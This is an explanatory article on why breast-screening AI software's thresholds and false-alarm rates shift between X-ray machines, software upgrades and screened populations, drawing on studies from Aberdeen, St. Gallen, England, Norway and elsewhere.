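Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the women without cancer and 75% of the women with it.

If a different X-ray machine adds 1 to every score, the difference between any two women's scores stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.95. But the threshold is still 1.645 and the scores of women without cancer now centre on 1, so the software flags 26% of them and 95% of women with cancer. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, the recall rate rises from 5.6% to 26.5%. The table also shows the opposite case, in which the machine subtracts 1 from every score.

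| | Original scores | Every score 1 higher | Every score 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Women without cancer flagged | 5% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 95% | 38% |
| Recall rate | 5.6% | 26.5% | 0.7% |
| Cancers flagged per 10,000 women (80 have cancer) | 60 | 76 | 30 |

With the higher scores, the software flags 16 more cancers per 10,000 women and raises about 2,080 more false alarms, or 130 for each extra cancer. With the lower scores, it raises hardly any false alarms but flags only half as many cancers as before. A screening service would notice the extra recalls within days. The drop in cancers flagged is harder to notice, because software that raises few false alarms can look as if it is working well, especially while human readers are still finding most of the cancers.

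Real shifts are less uniform than this. Mia's scores run from 0 to 1, so they cannot all rise by 1, but any change that keeps the women in the same order has the same kind of effect. Even adding 0.3 to every score in the example raises the false positives from 5% to 9%. If a shift affects only some of the women, the AUC falls slightly. When scores are 1 higher for half the women with cancer and half of those without, the AUC for the whole group drops from 0.95 to 0.93. The ten Norwegian centres differed by more than that, so few people would take such a drop as a warning.

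### Mia in Aberdeen

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a preset threshold that failed. The mammograms came from NHS Grampian's screening service, which took them between April 2016 and March 2019 on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. After the exclusions that Kheiron recommends, 55,916 examinations remained, including 450 with a screen-detected cancer. Kheiron ran Mia 2.0.1 on the images without access to the outcomes. University data scientists then linked the scores to the outcomes in a separate system that the company could not enter. The preset threshold, 0.1117, came from the British and Hungarian evaluation by Sharma and colleagues.

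Mia's AUC was 0.95. Leaving out interval cancers raised it somewhat, but Mia still ranked the mammograms well. At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Sensitivity was 97.3% and specificity 52.7%. Only one in 61 of the women Mia flagged had a screen-detected cancer.

Kheiron then received 16,204 of the Aberdeen examinations to work out a local threshold. It chose 0.2938, the score at which sensitivity and specificity were closest to equal. A second problem appeared with this threshold when the share of women flagged jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. According to the image metadata, each jump coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrades and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards.

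The timing is strong evidence that the upgrade caused the change in Mia's results. The study estimates that one machine was upgraded in September 2016 and three others in February, March and May 2019, while the fifth, a mobile unit, kept the old version. A change in the women screened or in the local case mix is unlikely to have followed that timetable, and Mia itself had not been updated. The human readers were not affected in the same way. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrades and 87.9% after, and specificity went from 95.1% to 95.6%. It is less clear how the images changed. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues note only that the new version included several enhancements that might affect the images.

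The upgrade does not explain most of the original failure, though. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 examinations came after an upgrade. Even if Mia had flagged all of them at the preset threshold, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the earlier ones to reach the total. The threshold was therefore already far off for images from version 1.7, probably because of the machine model. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several kinds of machine, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. Describing Mia as supporting Hologic machines was too coarse because it did not distinguish between these models. The Aberdeen data cannot separate the effect of the machine model from that of everything else about the site. The Swiss comparison is better suited to this because it compares machines within one programme.

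Kheiron chose two local thresholds, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8, which were about 2.4 and 3.9 times the preset one. Kheiron had few cancers from the upgraded machines to calibrate on, so it received another 35 cases from one of those machines. The researchers then tested the thresholds on the 45,444 examinations that had not been used to choose them, including 303 with screen-detected cancers.

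| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, two local thresholds | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Cancers flagged | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| False positives | 21,631 | 5,619 | 2,185 |

The local thresholds removed 16,012 false positives but missed 21 more cancers. Mia still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did, partly because Kheiron chose thresholds that made sensitivity equal to specificity. This rule gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In a population where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, a point of specificity affects far more women, so a screening service would normally choose a stricter threshold and accept lower sensitivity.

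Mia found 16 more cancers than the first reader, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067). The comparison also slightly favours the first reader, because it covers only screen-detected cancers. Mia flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers in the test data, including all three in which reviewers later saw a clear lesion on the earlier mammogram. At a recall rate of 13%, random flagging would have caught about 18.

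These problems can arise within one country. Aberdeen was a new site with a new machine model, but Mia may well have been trained on British mammograms. Ng and colleagues do not name the training countries, but the images came from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines, the same four makers used by the British and Hungarian centres in the earlier evaluation. This is consistent with British training data but does not prove it. The earlier evaluation had also already tested Mia at three English centres. When Aberdeen later ran Mia live, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the X-ray machines because of these earlier problems.

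### Thresholds that researchers choose afterwards

Most studies could not have discovered a problem like Aberdeen's, because they do not use a threshold fixed in advance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) lists how nine studies chose their thresholds. Three set it to match the specificity of human readers. Two chose the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on the same mammograms that they used to measure accuracy. The other four used a threshold that the vendor recommended or that was built into the system.

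In the three matched studies, specificity was between 96.6% and 97.9%, as the matching required. In the four with a vendor's or built-in cut-off, it was 76.3%, 81.0%, 84.7% and 93.0%. Some of that spread reflects different aims, since the lowest figure is from an American triage product, which would not be expected to have the specificity of a screening radiologist. But a programme cannot tell from a matched study where in such a range its own installation would fall. Across all nine studies, higher sensitivity tended to go with lower specificity (correlation −0.75 on the review's scale), as would be expected if the studies were applying different cut-offs to fairly similar scores.

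Matching the software's cut-off to human readers' sensitivity or specificity is a sensible way to compare the two, since neither can then look better just by flagging more women. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study from Southern Denmark, used two cut-offs, one matched to the first readers' average sensitivity and the other to their average specificity. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* chose a cut-off that gave the software the first reader's specificity of 97.6% in a sample with 1,254 cancers, and found a sensitivity of 68.3% for the software and 68.6% for the reader.

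Choosing the cut-off on the test data can make the software look slightly better than it is, but this is a minor concern in a large study. Kühl and colleagues had about 247,000 Danish examinations without cancer, enough to estimate very precisely the score that gives 97.7% specificity. Their threshold for Lunit's software was 80.99 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the default in the FDA's summary is equivalent to 10. In practice, a Danish service that installed the product with its default setting would have had no reason to choose 80.99, and could have found that threshold only by first scoring thousands of its own mammograms.

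The same applies to results based on a top percentage, such as Vara's in Norway. This method sets the share of flagged women in advance, so it cannot reveal a failure like Aberdeen's. A programme cannot wait for a year's mammograms before deciding whom to recall, so in daily practice it has to convert the percentage into a score threshold. It must calibrate that threshold on earlier local examinations and assume that scores will not shift.

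In small samples, choosing the cut-off afterwards makes the software look more accurate than it is. Castelo Branco and colleagues list the Turkish study, one of the two that used the Youden index, with 22,621 mammograms, but Ciurescu and colleagues count only 211 examinations in it, 110 of them with cancer. In a sample this small, the cut-off that performs best does so partly by chance and would probably perform less well on another 211 examinations.

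A matched or top-percentage result is therefore useful for estimating how many cancers the software can flag at an acceptable recall rate once someone has found the right threshold, but not for predicting how the software will perform when first installed.

### Preset thresholds that held

Whether a threshold has carried over depends on what it was meant to do. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Mia, the thresholds were set on data from women outside the study and were meant to balance sensitivity and specificity for screen-detected cancers. Mia flagged 88.2% of the screen-detected cancers across all the centres. Its specificity was 89.2% in Leeds on Hologic machines, 89.6% in Nottingham on GE machines and 89.9% in Lincolnshire on Siemens machines. In England, then, the thresholds achieved almost exactly the intended balance on three makes of machine.

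At the Hungarian provider, which used IMS Giotto machines, the software's specificity was 96.1%, so it raised far fewer false alarms than in England. Its sensitivity, counting interval cancers, was also higher, at 85.7% compared with 77% to 80% at the English centres, though the Hungarian figure includes only two years of interval cancers and the English ones three. Sharma and colleagues attribute the variation to regional differences. Someone who had planned the Hungarian workload from the English figures would have overestimated it by a factor of more than two.

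It is less certain that this study tested thresholds from elsewhere. The thresholds were set on data from women who were not in the study, but those women could have attended the same centres, where the study had excluded a random 6% of women. If the excluded women supplied the data, the thresholds were local. That would also help to explain why specificity was lower in Aberdeen, at 52.7%, with the same generation of the software and machines from the same maker as those in Leeds. The two studies define specificity a little differently, since Sharma and colleagues counted only women who had a clear mammogram about three years later, but this could hardly produce a gap of 37 percentage points. In the bell-curve example, a gap that large would require a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations.

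Transpara's threshold is easier to test because its scores from 1 to 10 are meant to divide women into tenths, so about 10% should get the top score. In Melbourne, *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* found that 10.6% did. The radiologists had recalled 9.7% of the same women. The machines included Hologic Dimensions units, but the result is not evidence about Mia, and a total close to 10% could combine scores that were too high on one make with scores that were too low on another. All the women were attending for the first time, when recall rates are highest. For women on later visits, a threshold that flags one in ten would be much further from the radiologists' recall rate.

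In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions by Larsen, Lee and colleagues, about 10% of examinations also got the top score. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which probably used Transpara too, since its scores run from 1 to 10, had more mixed results. Of the examinations without cancer, 9.1% got the top score, close to the intended 10%, but 23.9% got the lowest score, more than twice the intended share. The sample was enriched with cancers and may not represent everyone screened. Still, the imbalance matters for programmes that want to use both ends of the scale, because a threshold for flagging suspicious mammograms can carry over even when the one for clearing normal mammograms does not.

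The threshold that produced so many false alarms in Western Australia was the one the vendor recommended, according to Ciurescu and colleagues. Without knowing what specificity the vendor expected, it is hard to tell whether the threshold failed to carry over or would have flagged that many women anywhere. The software also ranked the mammograms poorly, so a wrong threshold was at most part of the problem.

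Lunit's software has been tested several times at the same nominal threshold of 10 out of 100. In South Korea, the company's home country, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports a specificity of 93.0% and a recall rate of 7.1%. Radiologists there had recalled 22.5% of the women, so the threshold was strict by local standards, though it looks lax compared with Danish practice. Specificity was 90% for hospital patients in Tokyo and 81.5% in the FDA's set of American mammograms. The yes-or-no AUC in Sam's abstract implies a specificity of about 80% in British Columbia, if sensitivity was the same as in the later paper.

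These tests used different versions of the software and very different samples, and the Tokyo study scored each breast separately, so the effect of moving to another country cannot be isolated from their figures. But the false-positive rate at the same setting ranged from 7% to about 20%, and a screening service that recalls 3% or 5% of women could not plan its clinics around such a wide range. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system needed its threshold reset even within the NHS.

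## How much of the shift comes from the X-ray machine and its software?

Lunit's false-positive rates varied across four countries, but researchers found a wider spread within a single screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. With the same threshold for all mammograms, another product flagged 23.5% of those from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. A machine can have this effect because a mammogram goes through several steps before it reaches the AI, and manufacturers differ at almost every one.

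### From the X-ray tube to the stored file

In mammography, an X-ray beam passes through the compressed breast. Fat lets more of the beam through than glandular tissue or a tumour does, so fat looks dark on the mammogram and tumours look white. This contrast depends on the beam's spectrum, or mix of photon energies. The tube voltage, the metal that emits the X-rays and a thin metal filter all shape the spectrum. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) describes two makes of machine at one European institution. Both produced X-rays from tungsten. The Siemens machines used a rhodium filter for every breast, while the Hologic machines changed to a silver filter for breasts thicker than about 70 millimetres.

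A lower dose makes the image grainier, because fewer X-rays mean more random noise. Screening units can choose the dose on some machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) found that British Siemens machines were set to between 80% and 150% of the manufacturer's standard dose, and only about a third used the standard. Most machines also have a grid that absorbs scattered X-rays, which would otherwise reduce contrast. Hologic has changed the design of its grid, and some Siemens machines leave the grid out for thin breasts and correct for the scatter in software.

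The detector then turns the X-rays into a raw image, with one number for each pixel. The Siemens and Hologic detectors in the study by Riveira-Martin and colleagues were both made of amorphous selenium, but the Siemens pixels were 85 micrometres wide and the Hologic pixels 70. Few hospitals keep raw images for long.

Hospitals do keep a processed version for radiologists to look at. The manufacturer's software reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye, and some information is likely to be lost. AI companies build their products for these processed images because raw ones are hard to obtain.

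Hospitals can also choose how their images look. Of the 116 GE Pristina machines in the British audit, 74 had one contrast setting and 40 had another. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and no two units used the same processing. One unit's Siemens equipment had processing settings that were named after the unit and appeared nowhere else in the audit.

The last step is writing the file, which contains the pixel values and a header describing how the machine made the image. Fujifilm machines at one Istanbul hospital stored brightness on the opposite scale to the other machines, so software that ignored the header would have read their images as negatives.

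Updates can change several of these steps at once. Hologic's release notes mention changes to the skin line, the brightness of implants and the processing for curved paddles. Mia's recall rate roughly tripled after the Aberdeen upgrade. Mackenzie and colleagues identify the new version as one that raised the dose for breasts up to 50 millimetres thick, although de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues give different version numbers. Machines are also updated at different times. Among 26 Hologic machines that one physics department followed from 2011 to 2024, between two and six software versions were in use at any one time, and one version stayed in use for ten years.

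### Why a network reacts to the look of an image

A convolutional network first passes small filters over the image, each computing a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. Suppose one filter subtracts the average of the surrounding pixels from the middle pixel, so it responds strongly to small bright dots such as calcifications. On a background of 100, a calcification with a brightness of 130 would give a response of 30, and a grain of noise with a brightness of 125 would give 25. Suppose also that, after training, the network treats responses of 30 or more as suspicious.

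If new processing increases all local differences by 40%, the calcification's value rises from 30 to 42 and the noise's from 25 to 35. The noise is now above the threshold of 30 and counts as suspicious, although nothing in the breast has changed. Softer processing could push a real calcification below the threshold. A radiologist soon gets used to a sharper picture, but the network cannot adapt because its weights are fixed.

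Real networks combine many filters and can learn to ignore differences that appear often enough in training. A network should therefore work better on images from machines that supplied many of its training images than on images from machines that supplied few. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* trained a separate model for each manufacturer, partly because their images looked so different.

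A network can also learn to recognise where an image came from and use that as a shortcut. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a research model and mammograms from three collections: screening examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador, digital images from China, and scanned American films. All the images were prepared in the same way, by cropping them to the breast and putting their brightness on a common scale. The model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC of 0.9998.

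The same researchers trained the model to pick out suspicious examinations in the Canadian screening data, where it reached an AUC of 0.737. Adding abnormal cases from the other two collections to the training data lowered the AUC to 0.644 with the Chinese cases, 0.640 with the American cases and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity dropped from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

The training data may explain why. Every normal image came from Canada, and every image from elsewhere was abnormal, so the model could learn to treat any sign that an image came from outside Canada as a sign of abnormality. That didn't help in the test, where all the images were Canadian. A company could create a milder form of this problem by training on cancer images mostly from one make of machine and normal mammograms mostly from another.

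This experiment is stronger evidence that a model can learn shortcuts than that X-ray machines cause them. Scanned film is easy to tell from digital images, and the collections also differed in their patients and in how obvious the abnormalities were. The model was far weaker than the commercial products, whose AUCs are mostly above 0.9.

If differences in brightness and contrast confuse a network, making the images more alike should help. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, tried this on 1,824 images of 468 patients from one Istanbul hospital, taken on machines from six makers. They sorted the images into two styles, which they call high-energy and low-energy, and adjusted the brightness of every image to match a low-energy reference. The adjustment replaces each brightness value p with a new value T(p):

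T(p) = the value q for which |C_source(p) − C_reference(q)| is smallest

C(p) is the share of breast pixels with a brightness of p or less. If 60% of the breast pixels in an image are at 1,800 or below, and 60% of those in the reference are at 1,400 or below, then 1,800 becomes 1,400. The calculation leaves out the black background, which would otherwise dominate it.

This adjustment, called harmonisation, improved results for diagnosis, radiologists' risk categories and breast density. It helped most with low-energy images, which made up only about a quarter of the collection. All the patients attended the same hospital, so differences between countries cannot explain the problem that harmonisation reduced.

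However, the networks had already trained on images from the same machines, and one maker, IMS, supplied 73% of them, so the experiment does not show that harmonisation would work for an unfamiliar machine. Harmonisation also cannot recover detail that the detector or the processing has blurred, because it only replaces one brightness value with another.

Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, come closer to testing unfamiliar machines. They trained research models to find masses in one set of images and tested them on five others, including images from different makers' machines within the British screening programme. The sets differed most noticeably in brightness and in the contrast between fat and glandular tissue. The best training method, which included standardising brightness, used no images from the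 new machines, yet in four of the five sets it worked better than further training on the new images. This suggests that part of the machine effect can be corrected without local data, at least for detecting masses.

### Three machines in one Swiss programme

The clearest evidence from a commercial product comes from *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, in which Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 mammograms from St. Gallen. The women were aged 50 to 69 and attended six screening sites in 2022 and 2023. The software could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones. According to an executive at iCAD, which makes the software, it was trained on about 6 million images from the United States and several European countries, including Switzerland. Most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The training data therefore included Swiss images,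 but probably few or none from the Philips machine.

The Philips MicroDose L50 scans narrow X-ray beams across the breast and counts individual photons, while the Siemens and GE machines expose the whole breast at once.

| | Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | GE Senographe Pristina | Philips MicroDose L50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 62 | 20 | 33 |
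| Interval cancers within one year | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Device's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

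The difference in scores between the machines remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was the woman's first screen. On a scale of 0 to 100, the adjusted mean score was 6.4 for Philips, 16.6 for Siemens and 15.8 for GE. Each site had only one type of machine at a time, so local habits such as positioning could have contributed. But the sites belonged to one programme with standardised reading, and their habits would have to differ greatly to lower the average score by about ten points.

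The researchers first used the Youden index to choose a single threshold, 23, for all three machines. At this threshold the software missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips images, but only two of 62 on Siemens images and two of 20 on GE images. Philips images therefore accounted for three quarters of the missed screen-detected cancers, which would have been hard to tell from the overall sensitivity of 83.8%.

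With separate thresholds, the software flagged 12.7% of mammograms instead of 18.6% and found two more screen-detected cancers in total. On Philips images, it still missed eight of the 33 screen-detected cancers. Radiologists had found all of these cancers on the same images, so the images contained enough information to detect them.

Bad ranking of Philips mammograms explains only part of the gap that remained. The Philips threshold was also the strictest in practice, flagging 8.4% of mammograms compared with 12.9% for Siemens. If the scores followed the bell curves of the earlier example, a Philips threshold with the same false-positive rate as the Siemens one would have caught about 83% of the screen-detected cancers instead of 76%. On Siemens images the software caught 94%. With 33 cancers, the difference between 83% and 94% is three or four women.

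The study is therefore much stronger evidence for a shift in scores than for a loss of ranking. The evidence for the shift comes from thousands of mammograms per machine, but the confidence interval for sensitivity on the Philips machine, at its own threshold, runs from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, so the results probably overstate performance a little. Even with separate thresholds, the AI flagged four times as many women as the programme had recalled (3.1%). A screening service would probably want stricter thresholds, and the study included too few cancers to show how the machines would compare at those.

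Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images, but also consider differences in image processing and positioning. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) report that three systems in Sweden did better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips images are not inherently hard for AI. The Swiss software was licensed for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew beforehand that its performance differed between them.

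The difference in scores between machines could also mislead radiologists who see the scores while reading mammograms. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on a Philips image, while about a quarter of all Siemens mammograms scored 21 or more. A radiologist used to Siemens scores might easily dismiss a cancer on a Philips image.

### Four makers, with steadier results

Sharma and colleagues evaluated Mia on 275,900 mammograms and reached a more reassuring conclusion, that its performance held up across X-ray machines from four makers. Their main analysis simulated double reading with Mia in place of the second reader. For every maker, the recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value were no more than 10% worse, in relative terms, than with two human readers.

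This simulation was a fairly undemanding test of the machines. When Mia and the first reader disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitration decision or, if there was none, the second reader's opinion. These human decisions corrected many of Mia's errors, whichever machine had caused them. They also overruled many of its correct flags, so only 27 of the 111 interval cancers Mia flagged counted as detected in the simulated double reading. Mia's false alarms did increase the share of examinations needing arbitration, from 3.3% to 12.3%.

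Mia's own results are more informative. The table sets them beside those of the first human readers, with sensitivity before specificity.

| Centre and maker | Examinations | Mia alone | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Hologic | 64,645 | 79.9% / 89.2% | 81.0% / 95.0% |
| Nottingham, GE | 69,045 | 76.9% / 89.6% | 77.8% / 97.3% |
| Lincolnshire, Siemens | 58,800 | 77.3% / 89.9% | 76.7% / 96.4% |
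| Hungary, IMS Giotto | 83,410 | 85.7% / 96.1% | 79.4% / 95.4% |

A shift between the English centres as large as the Swiss one would have been obvious. In a subset from 2015 with more complete follow-up, Mia's sensitivity varied more, from 72% in Nottingham to 85% in Leeds. But the first readers' sensitivity varied in the same way, from 67% to 83%, so the variation probably comes from differences in the recorded cancers rather than in the machines.

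Mia's specificity was much higher in Hungary than in England. The human readers' specificity in Hungary was within the English range, so the Hungarian mammograms were not simply easier to read. The difference could reflect regional differences or the X-ray machines, but all the Hungarian images came from IMS Giotto machines and none of the English ones did, so the two effects are indistinguishable in these data.

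The even English results also call for caution because Kheiron employed several of the authors, although an outside research organisation carried out the planned statistical analysis. The company had probably trained Mia on all four makes, although Sharma and colleagues do not list the training machines. They also write of "thresholds" in the plural. If Kheiron set a separate threshold for each make, the even results would show that calibration works, but the machine could still make a difference.

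Riveira-Martin and colleagues ran Transpara version 1.6.0 on 17,777 consecutive screening examinations from Siemens and Hologic machines. The software's training data included images from both makes. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens images and 0.92 on Hologic images, and they concluded that the software's accuracy did not depend on the equipment.

That holds for the ranking but not for the threshold. At a score of 10, the software flagged 13.6% of women without cancer on the Siemens machines and 10.3% on the Hologic machines, a difference far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic, but with only 33 Hologic cancers, that difference could easily be due to chance. On Hologic images, the AUC was also lower for examinations with a lower dose (0.85, against 0.96 at higher doses), but this is weak evidence at best because it rests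 on the same few cancers.

### How much of a country effect is a machine effect?

We can use the bell-curve example to put these results on one scale. For two false-positive rates at the same threshold, we calculate how far the scores of women without cancer would have to move to turn one rate into the other. For example, a change from 4.6% to 23.1% requires a move of 0.95 standard deviations of those scores.

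| Comparison | False-positive rates | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, three makers in England | 10.1% to 10.8% | 0.04 |
| Transpara, Siemens and Hologic at one institution | 13.6% and 10.3% | 0.2 |
| Mia, Leeds (Hologic) and Hungary (IMS Giotto) | 10.8% and 3.9% | 0.5 |
| Lunit, lowest and highest of four countries | 7% and about 20% | 0.6 |
| ProFound AI, Siemens and Philips in St. Gallen | 23.1% and 4.6% | 0.95 |

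These are rough figures for different products, and the Lunit row also mixes software versions and kinds of patient, but the largest shift in the table occurred within one canton. A machine effect of that size could produce the whole difference between England and Hungary or, for Lunit, between the four countries. Machines may not have caused those differences, but nobody can attribute them to the women or the country without first accounting for the equipment.

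The small shifts all occurred between makers whose machines had supplied training images, or very probably had. The largest shift involved a machine that was probably rare in the training data. Aberdeen fits this pattern, because Mia had been trained on images from other Hologic models but not from the one used there. A product may therefore be safer to use in a foreign programme whose machines were in its training data than in a nearby hospital whose machine was not. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the scores of Google's system shifted at NHS sites even though its training data came from the same country.

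The machine explains differences in ranking less well. The AUC hardly changed between the two makes of machine in the Transpara study, and the loss on Philips images in St. Gallen may be due to a few cancers. There is no good reason yet to attribute the AUC of 0.83 in Western Australia to the equipment.

National results also depend on which machines a country owns. In the British audit, 281 of the 498 machines were made by Hologic and none by Philips. Even a perfect result for ProFound AI in a British validation would not have revealed problems with images from Philips machines, which took a quarter of St. Gallen's mammograms. To separate the machine's effect from the country's, researchers would have to run one version of a product in two countries on the same machine model, with the same software version and processing settings. Any remaining shift would have to come from the women or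 from how the programme screens them.

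## How much does it matter who is screened and how the programme works?

The women in a new programme may be younger than those whose mammograms trained the software, or have denser breasts. The programme may also invite women less often or recall them more readily. Some of these differences affect how well the software ranks mammograms, and others affect how many it flags. If cancer is less common in the new programme, the share of flagged women who have it can fall by more than half, even if the software ranks mammograms just as well and flags just as many.

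### When cancer is rarer

Suppose an AI flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. If cancer affects 8 women in 1,000, then 10,000 screened women include 80 with cancer. The software flags 72 of them and 496 of the others, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 72 ÷ 568, or 12.7%. If cancer affects 3 women in 1,000, it flags 27 women with cancer and about 499 without, and the predictive value is 5.1%. For any cancer frequency p:

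PPV = sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The same AI flags nearly the same share of women in both programmes (5.7% and 5.3%), because almost everyone it flags is healthy. But for each cancer it flags, the first programme has to examine 7 healthy women and the second 18.

*Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which tested Lunit's software in Korea, is an extreme case. The 89,855 women were 43.5 years old on average, and only 1.6 per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Of the women the software flagged, 1.5% had cancer. If the rate had been 8 cancers per 1,000, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 7% of the flagged women would have had cancer.

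Age has this effect within a single programme too. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, report that human double reading at three English centres found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women under 60 and 10.2 per 1,000 older women. The predictive value of a recall was 12.8% for the younger women and 26.2% for the older women. The higher frequency of cancer in older women explains only part of that gap, since the figures also imply that radiologists recalled a smaller share of them.

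Predictive value can also be low because the software raises more false alarms. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,427 women screened at Johns Hopkins University's clinics, all on one model of Hologic machine. Cancer was about as common in women with a biopsy clip, a tiny marker that doctors leave in the breast after a needle biopsy, as in women with no earlier procedure (8.0 and 8.5 per 1,000). Yet the predictive value of Transpara's highest risk category was 4.9% in women with a clip and 13.6% in the others, because the software raised false alarms for 6.2% of healthy women with a clip and 2.7% of healthy women without one. This drop in predictive value is almost the same as in the worked example, so a programme that tracked only predictive value could not tell the two causes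 apart.

### Breast density, age and earlier surgery

The false-positive rate at Johns Hopkins was also high, at 5.9%, in women with earlier breast surgery, which can leave scars that look like cancer. These women were on average eight years older than those with no earlier procedure, but age probably explains little of the difference, because the women with clips were only two years older and had false alarms just as often. Programmes and studies differ in whether they include women who have had breast surgery. In St. Gallen, women who have had breast cancer can choose to attend, while the Korean researchers excluded everyone with a history of breast surgery and so removed a likely source of false alarms.

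Dense tissue can change both how the AI ranks women and how many it flags. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran Transpara on 99,489 Norwegian examinations, all from GE machines, and sorted them into four density grades. Their counts imply that 7.0% of cancer-free women in the lowest density grade got the top AI score, compared with 12.8% of those in the highest grade.

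Transpara gave its top score to similar shares of all cancers in the least dense and the densest breasts (79% and 76%). It seems to have done better in the densest breasts on both screen-detected cancers (95%, against 84% in the least dense) and interval cancers (12 of 25, against 3 of 9), although the numbers are small. The overall share was no higher because interval cancers, which are harder to flag, made up 40% of the cancers in the densest breasts and only 10% in the least dense. With similar sensitivity and nearly twice the false-positive rate, the software ranked mammograms less well in the densest breasts, as Lunit's did in British Columbia.

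Breasts tend to become less dense with age, which should make cancers easier to find. Schurz and colleagues report that three systems in Sweden did better in women over 70 than in women in their forties. But harmless calcifications, for instance in the arteries, also become more common with age, and software can wrongly flag them as cancer. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* describes such a false alarm from Transpara in a 71-year-old woman.

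The most direct evidence on age comes from Duke University in North Carolina. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial product on tomosynthesis examinations (layered images built from X-rays taken at several angles) of 4,855 women who had no cancer diagnosis in the following two years. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood* identifies the product as ProFound AI 3.0. At the vendor's threshold, the odds of a false alarm were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 as for those aged 51 to 60, and 0.6 times as high for those aged 41 to 50.

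### Ancestry

Nguyen and colleagues also compared racial and ethnic groups, adjusting for age and breast density. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of White women, it would wrongly flag about 14% of Black women and 7% of Asian women.

Nobody in the sample had cancer, so the study cannot show whether the software also missed fewer cancers in Black women. If all their scores were higher, it would have missed fewer, and the problem would be the threshold rather than the ranking. The cause of the higher scores is also unclear. RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) includes a 59-year-old Black woman's mammogram, which scored 96 because the software marked calcified arteries as suspicious. This suggests that race may partly stand in for something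 visible in the breast, though one image can't establish a general cause. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, race and age no longer predicted a research model's false positives once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

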